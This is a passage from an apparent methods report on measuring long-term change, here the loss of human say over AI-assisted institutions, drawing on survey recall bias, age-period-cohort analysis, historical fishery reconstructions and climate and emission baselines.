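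In another study, 387 Americans rated how kind, honest, nice and good people were at various dates. The average rating was 4.27 for the present, 4.96 for the year the respondent turned 20, 5.13 for the year they were born, and 5.14 for 20 years before that. People of different ages placed the start of the decline at about the time they were born. Older people reported a larger total decline, but only because they were describing more years.

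The 0.3% figure does not rule out a meaningful decline. If the share of people who say yes to a question fell steadily from 55% to 45% over the whole period, the year would still explain only about 0.3% of the variation in individual answers, because people disagree so much within each year. The surveys therefore rule out a collapse in everyday decency, but some of them are compatible with a decline of several points. A ten-point fall would be important for an indicator of human influence, so the indicator should show the change in points with a margin of error, not just the share of variation explained.

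Response shift could also keep survey results flat while the thing being measured changes. Mastroianni and Gilbert acknowledge that people in Los Angeles might have called traffic "heavy" in both 1942 and 2022, although it had grown enormously. They reply that most of their questions were about specific acts, and that phrases such as "let a stranger go ahead of you in line" have hardly changed in meaning. This is a good answer, and it supports asking about specific acts in any long-running survey.

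These findings mean that a headline such as "Most people say they have less control than they used to" would be very weak evidence of a loss of human influence. If the same habits of memory apply to control, a majority might have said so in 1970 and might say so again in 2050, whatever effect AI has in between.

### Better questions about the past and present

The most dependable way to avoid memory errors is to ask people about the present, using the same words each time. Researchers can then compare current answers with earlier ones instead of relying on anyone's memory of the past. This works only if the surveys begin before the change does, and people's standards for choosing an answer can still shift over time.

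When a survey must ask about the past, it can mark the period with an event that people can date. Loftus and Marburger (1983), in *Since the eruption of Mt. St. Helens, has anyone beaten you up?*, showed that such landmarks reduce forward telescoping. Interviewers in Madagascar have used a destructive 2009 cyclone this way (*What can be learned from fishers' perceptions for fishery management planning?*). *Patterns of Coral-Reef Finfish Species Disappearances Inferred from Fishers' Knowledge* used presidencies to mark decades in the Philippines. A survey on AI would do better to use a national election than the launch of a famous chatbot, because mentioning the chatbot would remind people of what they think AI has done.

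The order of questions also affects recall. Godlonton, Hernandez and Paz (2024), in *Can survey design reduce anchoring bias in recall data?*, found that farmers in Malawi recalled maize harvests substantially more accurately when asked about the previous season before the current one, presumably because they had not just stated a current figure to start from.

One remedy for response shift is to use anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of invented people whom respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. Suppose one vignette describes Ana, whose housing application the council has rejected. She can speak to an official who can reverse the decision, but it takes two months. In 2026 a respondent gives both himself and Ana a 6 for how much say they have. In 2036 he gives himself a 6 again but gives Ana an 8. Ana's situation is the same, so he is probably using the scale differently,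 and he now rates himself below someone he once rated as his equal.

This correction works only if people apply the same standard to Ana as to themselves and understand her situation the same way in both years. The second condition is harder to guarantee when technology is changing. By 2036, readers might assume that the official merely passes on what a program recommends, so the vignette should specify who reads the file and who decides. With several vignettes, ranging from very little say to a great deal, researchers could also check whether people are stretching one end of the scale.

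### Age, period and cohort

Even a survey with good questions may find that younger people report less say than older people. Researchers divide such differences into three effects. An age effect comes from how old people are, whenever they were born. For example, people may gain more say in their fifties because they hold senior jobs. A period effect comes from something that affects people of all ages at around the same time, such as a new law. A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born at different times, such as between those who have dealt with automated offices since childhood and those who haven't.

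In Bender and colleagues' interviews, line fishermen with more than 30 years' experience named 10.5 overexploited species on average, while beginners named 2.0. Bender and colleagues interpreted this gap as shifting baseline syndrome, which would be a cohort effect, meaning a difference between generations. But fishermen may instead learn about more species as they work, in which case today's beginners could name ten in 30 years' time. One round of interviews can't separate these explanations, because a person's age in a given year determines their birth year.

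Repeating the survey doesn't solve the problem, and the invented results below show why. They give the average answer, from 0 to 100, to the question "How much say do people have over decisions that affect them?"

| Age | 2026 | 2036 | 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| 35 | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| 45 | 55 | 50 | 45 |
| 55 | 60 | 55 | 50 |

One explanation is that answers depend only on birth cohort. Each cohort reports five points less say than the one born ten years earlier, and keeps that view for life. People born in 1991, for example, answer 50 at ages 35, 45 and 55. The national average then falls because younger people replace older ones.

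The other explanation also reproduces all 12 numbers, but without a cohort effect. Everyone's answer falls five points per decade because institutions are listening less, but it also rises five points for each decade of age, perhaps through seniority. People born in 1991 still answer 50 every time because the two effects cancel.

More data of the same kind would not separate the two explanations. Let *a*, *p* and *c* be the change in the answer per decade of age, calendar time and birth year. Because birth year equals survey year minus age, adding any number *k* to both *a* and *c* and subtracting it from *p* leaves the predictions unchanged. The cohort explanation has *a* = 0, *p* = 0 and *c* = −5. Setting *k* to 5 gives the other explanation, with *a* = 5, *p* = −5 and *c* = 0. Every value of *k* between 0 and 5 fits just as well. *Methodological insights in Bayesian Age-Period-Cohort analysis*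 (2025) explains that the arithmetic link between age, survey year and birth year leaves an infinite number of solutions.

Following the same people for years is useful for showing whether individuals change. But this method, too, can't show whether ageing or the times changed them, because someone who is ten years older is also answering ten years later.

Some quantities are the same in every solution. *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China* (2026), which analyses three national surveys from 2011 to 2022, describes two. The sum *a* + *p* is the change that one cohort reports as it ages, which is zero in the table. The sum *p* + *c* is the change between surveys among people of the same age, a loss of five points per decade. Surveys can also detect departures from a straight line, such as a sudden drop in one year or a generation that differs sharply from those before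 and after it.

Survey data can't separate the effects of age, period and cohort when reported influence declines steadily over decades, which is a problem for anyone studying gradual disempowerment. By contrast, if reported influence dropped ten points in 2031 and then levelled off, the break would point to something that happened around 2031.

### Choosing between explanations that fit equally well

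The traditional solution is to add a constraint, an assumption that rules out all but one of the possible answers. For example, an analyst might assume that two neighbouring groups have the same effect. In the invented survey, assuming that being 35 has the same effect as being 25 produces the cohort explanation, while assuming that being born in 1981 has the same effect as being born in 1971 produces the explanation with age and period effects. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, so the constraint determines the result, and only outside knowledge can justify it.

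The intrinsic estimator, a popular general-purpose method, instead uses a mathematical rule to pick, roughly, the solution with the smallest effects overall. The last row below shows the result of applying a simplified version of this rule to the three slopes in the example.

| Solution | Age, per decade | Period, per decade | Cohort, per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort only | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Age and period | +5 | −5 | 0 |
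| Smallest effects overall | +1.7 | −1.7 | −3.3 |

The last row was chosen without using any information about people or institutions. Its small numbers are no more likely to be true than large ones, even though the row looks like a sensible compromise.

Hierarchical models make the assumption harder to see. They typically treat survey years and birth cohorts as groups whose effects vary randomly around zero, while age remains an ordinary predictor. The software then returns a single answer without requiring the analyst to specify a constraint. According to *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019), this can't solve the problem, which is inherent in any attempt to separate the additive effects of age, survey year and birth cohort. Grouping ages and birth years into intervals of different widths doesn't solve it either.

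A hierarchical model can pull the steady cohort trend towards zero. The sociologists Ethan Fosse and Christopher Winship have made this criticism, and *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China* discusses it. In the invented survey, this pull would favour the age-and-period explanation even if the cohort explanation were true. A newspaper might then report that generations hardly differ, even though the model started from an assumption close to that.

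Fosse and Winship propose bounding instead. The analyst keeps every solution that fits the data, states assumptions about the direction or size of the effects, and reports the range that remains. In the example, suppose people agree that ageing doesn't reduce a person's say, and that neither later years nor later birth increases it. The age effect could then be from 0 to +5 per decade, and the period and cohort effects could each be from −5 to 0. Both of the original explanations fit these assumptions.

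If we also assume that ageing alone raises the answer by no more than two points per decade, the period effect must lie between −2 and 0 and the cohort effect between −5 and −3. Cohorts then account for at least three of the five points lost. If ageing could add up to four points, the minimum for cohorts drops to one. Bounding seems clearly the best of these methods for a public indicator, because critics can see which assumption produces the conclusion and change it. However, the range from plausible assumptions may be too wide to be of much use.

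### What to ask in the first wave

A survey of human influence over AI-run systems can add new topics later, but it can't go back and collect present-day answers from its first year. These questions should therefore be in it from the start:

| Kind of question | Possible wording | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A specific act | "Since the last national election, have you asked a person to reconsider a decision by a public office?" | Meaning should stay stable, and the election limits telescoping |
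| The result | "Did anyone change the decision?" | Records whether asking had any effect |
| A general rating | "How much say do you have over decisions that affect you, from 0 to 10?" | Shows how people see their own position |
| Vignettes | Ratings of four or five invented people on the same scale | Detect a moving scale |
| Remembered change | "How much say did you have in 2020?", asked before the question about today | Measures beliefs about the past, not the past itself |

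From the second wave on, interviewers could ask returning respondents about change "since our last interview" instead of since the election. They could also ask them to recall their first answers. Comparing the recalled answers with the original ones would show how far memory errs on this subject, much as the logbooks did for fishing. For this, the survey needs to keep a group of the same respondents, while adding young adults in each wave to stay representative of the whole population.

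Interviewers should record each person's birth year, the interview date and, where possible, when their employer or local office began using AI. People of the same age will encounter AI in different years, so researchers can compare them without first separating the effects of age, period and cohort. Such comparisons would miss any effect that reached everyone at once, including people whose own office had not yet changed.

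The survey would still measure only what people notice and report, and people can misjudge even how AI affects their own work. If reported influence fell by half a point a year at every age for 30 years, the survey could show that fall, but its answers alone could not show how much came from institutions that had stopped listening and how much from younger people, who had always reported less influence, replacing older ones.

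## Recovering past conditions from archives, logbooks and physical traces

Surveys don't cover the years before they began, and people's memories of those years are unreliable. Researchers can instead use what people wrote down, photographed or threw away at the time, as historical ecologists have long done to reconstruct past ecosystems. Pinnegar and Engelhard (2008), in *The 'shifting baseline' phenomenon*, note that most fishery assessments cover less than 30 years, although people had been depleting some stocks for centuries before that.

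Old records rarely contain the quantity a researcher wants. A schooner's log might give the day's catch, but not the number of fish left in the sea. According to *The potential of historical ecology to aid understanding of human–ocean interactions*, researchers can seldom recover absolute numbers from historical sources, and more often work with catches or catch rates. Estimating how many fish there were from these figures always requires assumptions.

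### Estimating a stock from its catches

In the 1850s, crews of schooners from Beverly, Massachusetts, kept daily logs of where they fished on the Scotian Shelf, off Nova Scotia, and how many cod they caught. *The history of ocean resources* (Rosenberg, Bolster and colleagues, 2005) used the logs from 1852 to 1859 to estimate how much cod the shelf held in 1852.

Historians have good reasons to trust the logs. Fishermen were paid by the number of fish they landed, while merchants weighed the dried catch, so two parties with different interests kept separate accounts. A federal subsidy depended on the size of the vessel, so nobody gained by exaggerating the catch. Crews also noted the catches of vessels they met at sea, which historians can check against those vessels' own logs where both survive.

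The method works because catching a known number of fish makes the rest harder to catch. Suppose the daily catch is proportional to the number of fish left. If a fleet takes *C* fish and its daily catch falls by a fraction *f*, the starting number was *N* = *C*/*f*. For example, if a fleet takes 100 million fish and its daily catch halves, the stock must have started at 200 million. The Beverly fleet's catch rate, adjusted for vessel size, fell by over 50% in seven years. The full model also allows for natural deaths and young fish joining the stock.

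The total catch was harder to establish, because most of the other vessels' logs are lost. Rosenberg and colleagues assumed that 75% of these vessels fished the shelf all season and that each caught as much as a Beverly vessel, since the vessels were about the same size. From the resulting total, the model estimated a stock of 1.26 million tonnes of cod in 1852. The stock at the time of the study was under 50,000 tonnes, about 4% of the 1852 estimate.

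The paper draws a confidence interval on a graph without printing its limits, but it reports what happens when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Cod in 1852 (million tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.26 |
| Part-time Beverly vessels caught none of their fish on the shelf, or all of them | 1.26 to 1.27 |
| Natural death rate 50% higher | 0.95 |
| Young fish exceed natural deaths by 25% | 0.93 |
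| Young fish fall short of natural deaths by 25% | 1.94 |

So the estimate depends a lot on how fast the cod were reproducing, which nobody recorded, and very little on the part-time vessels. Even the lowest figure is more than 18 times the recent stock. A separate estimate, based on the productivity of cod in the late 20th century, is that the shelf could support 1.15 million tonnes.

Climate, and not only fishing, may have driven the catch rate down. Rose (2004), in *Reconciling overfishing and climate change with stock dynamics of Atlantic cod*, modelled 500 years of cod off neighbouring Newfoundland and could reproduce the 19th-century declines only by including climate. If climate also contributed to the decline on the Scotian Shelf, the 1852 estimate is probably too low. In the example above, if fishing alone would have reduced the daily catch by 30% instead of 50%, there must have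 been 333 million fish at the start.

For managers, the most important argument is over what counts as recovery. In New England, many people held that cod stocks would be fully rebuilt at their 1980s level. On the Scotian Shelf and in nearby waters, the 1980s peak was nearly 300,000 tonnes, about a quarter of the 1852 estimate. A Canadian government report, *4X5Y Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment in 2024* (2026), puts the spawning stock on the western part of the shelf and in the Bay of Fundy at 2,666 tonnes in 2025, below even the stock's lower reference point of 11,150 tonnes.

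### Records of unusual things

People tend to record and keep what impressed them. In Key West, Florida, crews from two charter-boat companies hung the day's largest fish on a board at the dock for passengers to pose with, and a local photographer took pictures from 1956 to 1985. *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys* (McClenachan, 2009) uses these pictures as a baseline from before anyone had collected proper data. McClenachan also photographed the fish that the same two companies displayed in 2007. Because the boards had not changed size, she used them as a ruler to measure 1,275 fish, then converted length to weight with standard formulas for each species.

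The average trophy fish weighed 19.9 kg in the late 1950s and 2.3 kg in 2007. The standard errors were 1.5 kg and 0.3 kg, so the drop is too large to be explained by sampling error. The average fell because small snappers had replaced large groupers, while most kinds of fish had not become significantly smaller. This shift was partly because the law now protects two of the biggest grouper species, but the decline remained significant when McClenachan left out protected species.

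The comparison works because the crews chose fish for the board in the same way throughout. Official samplers who measured the whole catch on one of the boats found an average length of about 33 cm, compared with 42 cm for the 2007 trophies. Comparing 1950s trophies with a modern whole catch would therefore have shown a 64% fall in length instead of 54%. A study of Galapagos grouper, *So Long and Thanks for All the Fish*, also used archival photographs, but could not establish whether the photographers had favoured large fish or left them out.

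McClenachan also looked at the prices advertised in the pictures. Adjusted for inflation, a day's fishing cost between $40 and $48 throughout the period, and passenger numbers did not fall between 1982 and 2006. Customers kept paying the same for fish that weighed 88% less, so bookings would not have revealed the decline. Her adviser, Jeremy Jackson, told Aguilera (2009) that managers had also misjudged the reefs, mistaking those of the 1980s for pristine ones.

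### Allowing for better boats

A fleet with better equipment can land as many fish as before while the stock shrinks. *Once upon a Time in the Mediterranean* cites an estimate that fishing efficiency rises by 1–2% a year. A captain could truthfully report the same daily catch for 50 years even though the stock had fallen by 39% if his efficiency rose by 1% a year, or by 63% if it rose by 2%.

Ruth Thurstan, who also led the Queensland logbook study, addressed this problem for British trawlers. *The effects of 118 years of industrial fishing* (Thurstan, Brockington and Roberts, 2010) uses government statistics on landings of bottom-living fish such as cod and plaice. The government began collecting these statistics on the recommendation of an 1885 inquiry, which lacked the data to determine whether trawling was depleting the sea.

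Researchers compared landings in England and Wales between 1889 and 2007 by measuring the trawl fleet's power in "smack units", where one unit is the catching power of a smack, a sailing trawler, of the late 1880s. They multiplied the number of large trawlers each year by an estimate of how many smacks each was worth, then divided landings by the total. Landings fell by a factor of 4.3 over the period, but landings per unit of fishing power fell by a factor of 17, or 94%. For haddock the fall was 99.1%.

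This correction is approximate, despite its precise figures. Thurstan and colleagues had estimates of fishing power for only some years and interpolated the rest. The estimates are for a North Sea trawler fishing for cod, although the fleet also caught other fish elsewhere. The official definition of a large vessel changed twice. Nobody knows how many fish the crews threw back, but adding 50% to landings since 1983 to allow for this still leaves a fall of over 91%.

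Two other problems are harder to correct. Between the wars, the fleet moved into Arctic and West African waters it had not fished before, and landings per unit rose, so the index doesn't track a single area of sea. After 1983, European quotas influenced what crews could land. Spawning stocks of seven major species fell by 43% between 1983 and 2007, while the index fell by only 5%. Thurstan and colleagues therefore think 94% understates the loss.

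### Traces that nobody meant to leave

Some evidence of past conditions survives though nobody meant to record it. A fish's ear bones, or otoliths, grow in layers that take up chemicals from the water. Barium is usually more plentiful in estuaries than in the open sea, so the amount in the inner layers can show where a fish spent its youth.

In *Overcoming Shifting Baselines*, Lilkendey, Hegg and colleagues (2025) used a laser to analyse the ear bones of 213 New Zealand snapper, the oldest of which came from Māori middens, or refuse heaps. The researchers compared fish that had grown at different rates using dynamic time warping, a computer method that stretches sequences so their shapes line up. They then sorted the fish into two groups, one of which had high barium early in life.

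| Period | Number of fish | Share in the high-barium group |
|---|---|---|
| 13th–14th centuries | 15 | 80% |
| 15th century | 43 | 95% |
| 17th–18th centuries | 5 | 100% |
| 1975 | 20 | 50% |
| 2016–2020 | 130 | 30% |

Lilkendey and colleagues conclude that young snapper have largely abandoned estuaries, and that New Zealand's industrial revolution in the 19th century was the tipping point. The first conclusion is plausible, but it assumes that cooking and burial did not change the bones' chemistry, and that people in each period caught a similar mix of snapper. The researchers discarded burnt bones and trimmed the ends of their measurements to reduce contamination. However, the two groups overlap heavily, with a separation score of 0.053 on a scale where 1 means a clean separation.

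The evidence for the date of the tipping point is much weaker. The study has no fish from between the 18th century and 1975, so the change could have happened at any time in that gap, or gradually across it.

None of the four records begins with an untouched sea. People had fished the Scotian Shelf commercially since at least 1539, and fishing had reduced Florida's sharks before the first photograph. British fishermen were complaining about declining stocks by 1863. The oldest snapper date from when settlers were already clearing New Zealand's forests. At best, the reconstructions therefore give a minimum for the total loss.

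Recovered data can still be good enough to use. *New insights into the recent collapse of Eastern Baltic cod* points out that measurement error is unlikely to explain a large contrast between periods. The official assessment of Eastern Baltic cod now includes recovered data going back to 1946.

### Finding out who used to decide

An agency that wants to know how much its staff decided before it adopted AI has a similar problem. Nobody kept a record of "human influence", but the agency can look for evidence of it in ordinary records. Case files show who signed a decision and often why. Appeals show whether anyone could get the decision changed. Staffing and time-use data show how much attention people could give each case. Edit histories of documents and code show who proposed a change and who objected. Web archives preserve how people wrote and argued before generative AI.

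These records need corrections much like those for fishing power, because a drop in overrides doesn't necessarily mean that officials lost influence. Suppose officials overrode 400 of a program's 10,000 recommendations in 2026 and 200 of 10,000 in 2032, and every override corrected a mistake. If the program made 800 mistakes in 2026 and 250 in 2032, the share that officials caught rose from 50% to 80%. If it made 800 mistakes in both years, the share fell from 50% to 25%. To tell these cases apart, somebody has to recheck a sample of recommendations independently and record how long officials spent on each.

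A zero can be even harder to interpret. In *Does a historical catch record support a stable latent structure*, a study of catch records from Lake Biwa in Japan, about a third of the entries analysed are zeros, and nobody can now tell what they meant. Likewise, if an override log has no entries for March, officials may have agreed with everything, they may have checked nothing, or the logging may have failed.

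The Beverly logs are credible because nobody profited from falsifying them, but an agency that keeps an override log to prove to a regulator that people are in charge has a reason to exaggerate the number of overrides. Computer timestamps would provide a useful check on such a log, as the merchants' scales did for the cod logs.

Lawyers, journalists and archivists are more likely to keep the file on a famous dispute than on a routine approval, just as anglers are more likely to photograph a large fish than a small one. People also usually think hardest about disputes, so a historian in 2050 who had only the famous files from 2020 would probably overestimate how much thought officials gave to an ordinary case. Even a complete archive from 2020 would not show people deciding everything unaided, because many offices used scoring formulas and rule-based software long before generative AI.

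In *New challenges for the Human Oceans Past agenda*, Holm, Barrett and colleagues (2022) warn that researchers increasingly analyse large historical datasets without understanding their biases. Archives of office records will be far larger than any collection of ships' logs, so researchers using them will be tempted to make the same mistake.

### What to save now

Agencies routinely destroy old case files, often for good reasons. EU data protection law bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than necessary, although it allows longer storage for public archives, research and statistics. AI system logs may disappear sooner. The EU's AI Act requires the automatic logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which is far too short to measure change over decades.

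Other records keep the same name while their content changes. A supplier updates its software, and nobody can rerun the old version. Programmers combine many small edits into one before filing them, which hides who disputed what. A job title such as "caseworker" can stay the same while software takes over most of the work, so a staffing table may show no change.

The mixing of human and machine text is the hardest problem to undo. A signed letter used to be decent evidence that a person had composed the reasons in it. Once software drafts the letters, a signature may show only that someone glanced at the text. The date on a web page proves little, because the owner may have rewritten the page since. A copy archived in 2021 can't contain text from ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, though it may contain spam and machine translation from older programs.

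| Record | Main threat | What to save |
|---|---|---|
| Routine case files | Scheduled destruction | A random sample from every year, with drafts and notes |
| Overrides and appeals | Short log retention, ambiguous zeros | Counts of cases checked, changed and never checked |
| Staffing and time use | Titles that outlast the work | Hours spent on each task, and the staff manual in force |
| Decision software | Updates | Each version where possible, or its answers to a fixed set of test cases |
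| Documents and code | Merged edits, unlabelled AI text | Full edit histories, with AI contributions marked from now on |
| Web pages | Rewriting, machine-written text | Dated copies in more than one archive |

Later researchers would need the staff manuals and test cases to interpret the files, just as researchers in Key West needed the display boards to estimate the size of fish in old photographs. Without them, a researcher could see that officials approved 70% of claims in 2026 but not what the rules told them to do, or what the software would have recommended.

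An agency could use a random sample of 1,000 files a year, with names removed, to estimate the share of decisions in which an official departed from the standard guidance. The estimate would be accurate to within about three percentage points whether the agency handled 50,000 cases or five million, so it doesn't need to save every file, which would be expensive and bad for privacy. The sample would include too few rare events to study them well. If 0.5% of claimants appeal, for example, it will contain only about five appeals, so the agency should also keep a larger set of appeals and record how it chose them.

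## Fixing a historical reference period: the preindustrial baseline and emission base years

Once the records exist, someone still has to decide which years to compare the present with. For example, in the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to hold warming "well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels" and to try to limit it to 1.5°C, but they didn't specify which years counted as pre-industrial. Depending on the years chosen, the world either passed 1.5°C some years ago or will pass it in about 2030.

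### Why 1850–1900

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses the average temperature of 1850–1900 to approximate the preindustrial level. It explains in a footnote to the 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* that these are the earliest years with sufficiently complete observations of the globe. Climate-model runs also tend to start around then, as Ballinger (2026) points out.

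Scientists generally accept that people affected the climate before 1850, by which time greenhouse gas concentrations had been rising for about a century. Governments also had doubts about calling 1850–1900 "pre-industrial". According to *Estimating Changes in Global Temperature Since the Preindustrial Period* (Hawkins, Ortega and colleagues, 2017), the final draft of an IPCC report used the term for those years, and governments deleted it before approving the text in 2013. In 2015 they used the term in the Paris Agreement without defining it.

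Hawkins and colleagues looked for the period that best fits the name "preindustrial". They wanted one close to the present, with little human influence and ordinary solar and volcanic activity, and long enough to average out slow natural swings. They settled on 1720–1800. Before 1720, the sun was unusually weak and several large volcanic eruptions had cooled the planet. After 1800, the sun weakened again and there were more eruptions, including Tambora in 1815.

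Few people were measuring temperature between 1720 and 1800, so Hawkins and colleagues estimated it in three ways. They worked backwards from known influences on the climate, examined simulations of the past thousand years, and scaled up long local records. The record for central England covers only 0.005% of the Earth's surface but follows the global average quite well over decades. The simulations disagreed so much that the researchers relied mainly on the other two methods. They concluded that 1850–1900 was a reasonable substitute for the earlier period because it was only about 0.05°C warmer, a difference that was not statistically significant.

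### How much warming came earlier

The IPCC estimated in 2021 that the world warmed by about 0.1°C between 1750 and 1850–1900, and that people caused between 0.0 and 0.2°C of warming over that time. Most later evidence falls within this range.

*An observational record of global gridded near-surface air temperature change* (Morice, Berry and colleagues, 2025) extends the thermometer record back to 1781, partly by using air temperatures measured on ships. The years before 1850 were cooler, partly because of volcanic eruptions. However, most of the early weather stations were in Europe and eastern North America. *New data raises questions about how much the Earth has warmed* (Mooney, 2025) reports that Ballinger's team combined this record with climate models and attributed 0.09°C of warming between 1750 and 1850 to people.

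Ice cores help estimate preindustrial temperatures where thermometer records are missing, because they contain air from before 1700. In *Estimated human-induced warming from a linear temperature and atmospheric CO2 relationship*, Jarvis and Forster (2024) plotted each year's global temperature since 1850 against the carbon dioxide in the air. The points fell close to a straight line, rising 1.06°C for every 100 parts per million (ppm). Carbon dioxide had stayed near 280 ppm until 1700, so Jarvis and Forster extended the line back to that level to estimate the temperature before people had much effect.

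By this method, human-caused warming in 2023 was 1.49°C above the pre-1700 level and 1.31°C above the 1850–1900 level. Carbon dioxide in 1850–1900 was already 10 ppm above its pre-1700 level, which accounts for 0.11°C of the gap. The rest arises because the temperatures recorded in those years average slightly above the line, though they are the least certain in the series. Jarvis and Forster acknowledge that the straight line may be partly a coincidence, since other gases and particles also affect the climate.

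A much higher estimate came from sea sponges. Malcolm McCulloch of the University of Western Australia led a team that measured strontium and calcium in the skeletons of Caribbean sponges, some of them 300 years old. The ratio of the two varies with water temperature. The team concluded that warming was 0.5°C greater than the IPCC's figure and had passed 1.5°C in about 2010–12.

Tandon (2024) collected replies from other climate scientists in *Scientists challenge 'flawed communication' of study claiming 1.5C warming breach*. Gabi Hegerl objected that one location can't represent the globe. Duo Chan was puzzled that the sponges implied faster warming in the ocean than on land in the late 19th century, although oceans normally warm more slowly. Yadvinder Malhi noted that only 2.5% of human emissions to date occurred between 1750 and 1900. McCulloch's team had shown that the sponges followed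 global sea temperatures over about the last 50 years, but that is weak evidence for adding half a degree to estimates of global warming in the 19th century.

Several of the critics also made an argument that would hold even if the sponge data were correct. The Paris limit of 1.5°C depends on its baseline, and studies of the dangers of 1.5°C measured warming from the late 19th century. Lowering the baseline by 0.5°C while keeping the 1.5°C figure would make the limit half a degree stricter, without any new evidence that the climate is more dangerous or that heatwaves and floods would arrive sooner.

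Jarvis and Forster are more open to a change because policymakers have not yet defined how they will measure warming. But they accept that adopting their baseline would mean 1.5°C had effectively been reached. The critics seem right about the Paris limit, but the earlier baseline is better for measuring how far people have altered the climate in total.

### When warming passes 1.5°C

Human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025, measured from 1850–1900, according to an international study that Igini (2026) describes in *Human Activities Pushed Global Warming to 1.37C in 2025*. Climate Change Tracker's *Historic Human-Induced and Observed Global Warming* gives the current rate as about 0.27°C per decade. At that rate, adding 0.1°C to the estimate of past warming brings forward the date of crossing any given warming limit by almost four years. The dates below assume that warming follows a straight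 line before and after mid-2025, and that all the earlier warming was human-caused.

| Baseline | Warming before 1850–1900 | Total by 2025 | Passes 1.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850–1900 | Not counted | 1.37°C | 2030 |
| 1720–1800 (Hawkins and colleagues) | 0.05°C | 1.42°C | 2028 |
| 1750 (IPCC) | 0.1°C | 1.47°C | 2026 |
| Before 1700 (Jarvis and Forster) | 0.18°C | 1.55°C | 2023 |
| Sponge record | 0.5°C | 1.87°C | 2011 |

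Some papers use other baselines. *Young People's Burden*, a 2016 paper, uses 1880–1920 because earlier instruments covered too little of the world. *Remarks on the acceleration of global warming and the imminent breach* (2026) starts from a fitted trend that leaves out the first 30 years of data, which puts its baseline well below the 1850–1900 average.

The averaging window is a separate choice from the baseline. All the figures in the next table use 1850–1900 as the baseline, but some are above 1.5°C and others below it because they average over different periods.

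| Period | Warming above 1850–1900 |
|---|---|
| November 2026 (preliminary) | 2.05°C |
| October 2026 | 1.75°C |
| Calendar year 2024 | 1.55°C |
| Calendar year 2025 | 1.43°C |
| Average of 2016–2025 | 1.26°C |

The November figure comes from Copernicus, the EU's climate service, and is cited in Zhang and Zhu's *Global Monthly Temperature May Be 2°C Above Pre-Industrial for the First Time* (2026). The previous monthly record was 1.78°C, in December 2023. Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026) reports that 2026 will be the second calendar year above 1.5°C, after 2024, and that Copernicus expects the average for 2023–2026 to exceed it too. A very strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, is adding to this year's heat.

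None of this means the world has broken the Paris limit as scientists usually interpret it. The IPCC dates the crossing to the middle of the first 20-year period in which warming averages more than 1.5°C. If human-caused warming passes 1.5°C in 2030 and natural swings cancel out, that period will end in about 2040. The 20-year window therefore delays confirmation by a decade but doesn't change the crossing date, whereas using an earlier baseline does.

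By 2026 the baseline was settled in practice, though the treaty had not changed. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, labels 1850–1900 "pre-industrial" in the chart accompanying *Earth's climate swings increasingly out of balance* (2026), and Copernicus uses the same years. The treaty also does not specify whether the limit applies to all warming or only the human-caused part, or how many years to average the warming over.

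Even when the dates of a baseline are settled, the temperature assigned to them can change. In 2018, the IPCC estimated that the planet had warmed by 0.87°C between 1850–1900 and 2006–2015. In 2021, it raised that estimate to 0.94°C because researchers had better data and methods, not because the planet had warmed further. As a result, the impacts that scientists had associated with 1.5°C of warming now corresponded to 1.57°C.

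Hawkins and colleagues suggested avoiding the problem by restating the limit relative to a recent, well-measured period such as 1986–2005. They put the warming up to that period at between 0.55 and 0.80°C, so a limit of 1.5°C would become 0.70 to 0.95°C above the recent period. At today's rate, warming would take about nine years to go from the lower end of that range to the upper. Governments would have to pick one number, and could then tell much more precisely when warming had reached it. But they would be settling the uncertainty by negotiation, and every country would know which number gave it more time.

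### Two baselines for the weather

When a forecaster says a day is warmer than normal, "normal" usually means a 30-year average, which meteorologists call a climate normal. Since a 2015 rule change, the World Meteorological Organization has updated its standard normals every ten years, and the current ones cover 1991–2020. It also keeps 1961–1990 as a fixed reference period for measuring long-term climate change.

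The renewed normals help people make decisions that depend on the weather they are likely to get. Averages from the 1960s would mislead a farmer choosing a crop or a power company estimating demand for heating. People who want to know how much the climate has changed in total need the fixed period, because a rolling baseline can't show this.

October 2026 was 0.90°C above the 1991–2020 average but 1.75°C above that of 1850–1900, according to Headwaters Wire's *October 2026 was warmest October globally, Copernicus says* (2026). If the 2001–2030 average were 0.25°C warmer than the 1991–2020 average, an equally hot October would be only 0.65°C above the new average.

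Changing the reference period doesn't change the measured rate of warming, because it shifts every year's figure by the same amount. A reader who has the whole series can convert it from one baseline to another with a single subtraction. Problems arise when a newspaper prints one month's figure without its baseline, or compares this year's figure with one from a decade ago that used an older baseline.

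An old baseline takes work to maintain because newer records may not cover it. Climate scientists compare each weather station's readings with its own average for 1961–1990, so a station that opened in 1995 has no baseline. In an earlier version of the data that Morice and colleagues used, the number of usable stations had fallen below 90% of its 1970s peak by 1991, mostly for this reason. They estimated the missing averages from neighbouring stations, which helped raise the number of usable stations from 7,983 to 11,134. Where they could check the estimates against real averages, the typical difference was about 0.2°C.

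Such repairs depend on neighbouring stations that were open in both periods. Keeping a fixed baseline for decades therefore requires some measurements that continue unchanged, even after most others have been replaced.

### Base years for emission targets

Countries usually express emission targets as a percentage cut from a base year. The choice of base year matters more than the choice of a temperature baseline, because it determines how many tonnes each percentage point represents. If emissions in 2005 were *g* times those of 1990, a cut of *r* from 2005 equals a cut of 1 − (1 − *r*)*g* from 1990.

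Canada is a good example because it has used both years. It emitted roughly 610 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 1990 and 760 million in 2005, not counting land use and forests, so *g* is about 1.25. The table applies these rounded figures to three of Canada's pledges.

| Pledge | Target, million tonnes | Compared with 1990 | Compared with 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol (1997), for 2008–2012 | 573 a year | 6% lower | 25% lower |
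| Copenhagen Accord (2010), for 2020 | 631 | 3% higher | 17% lower |
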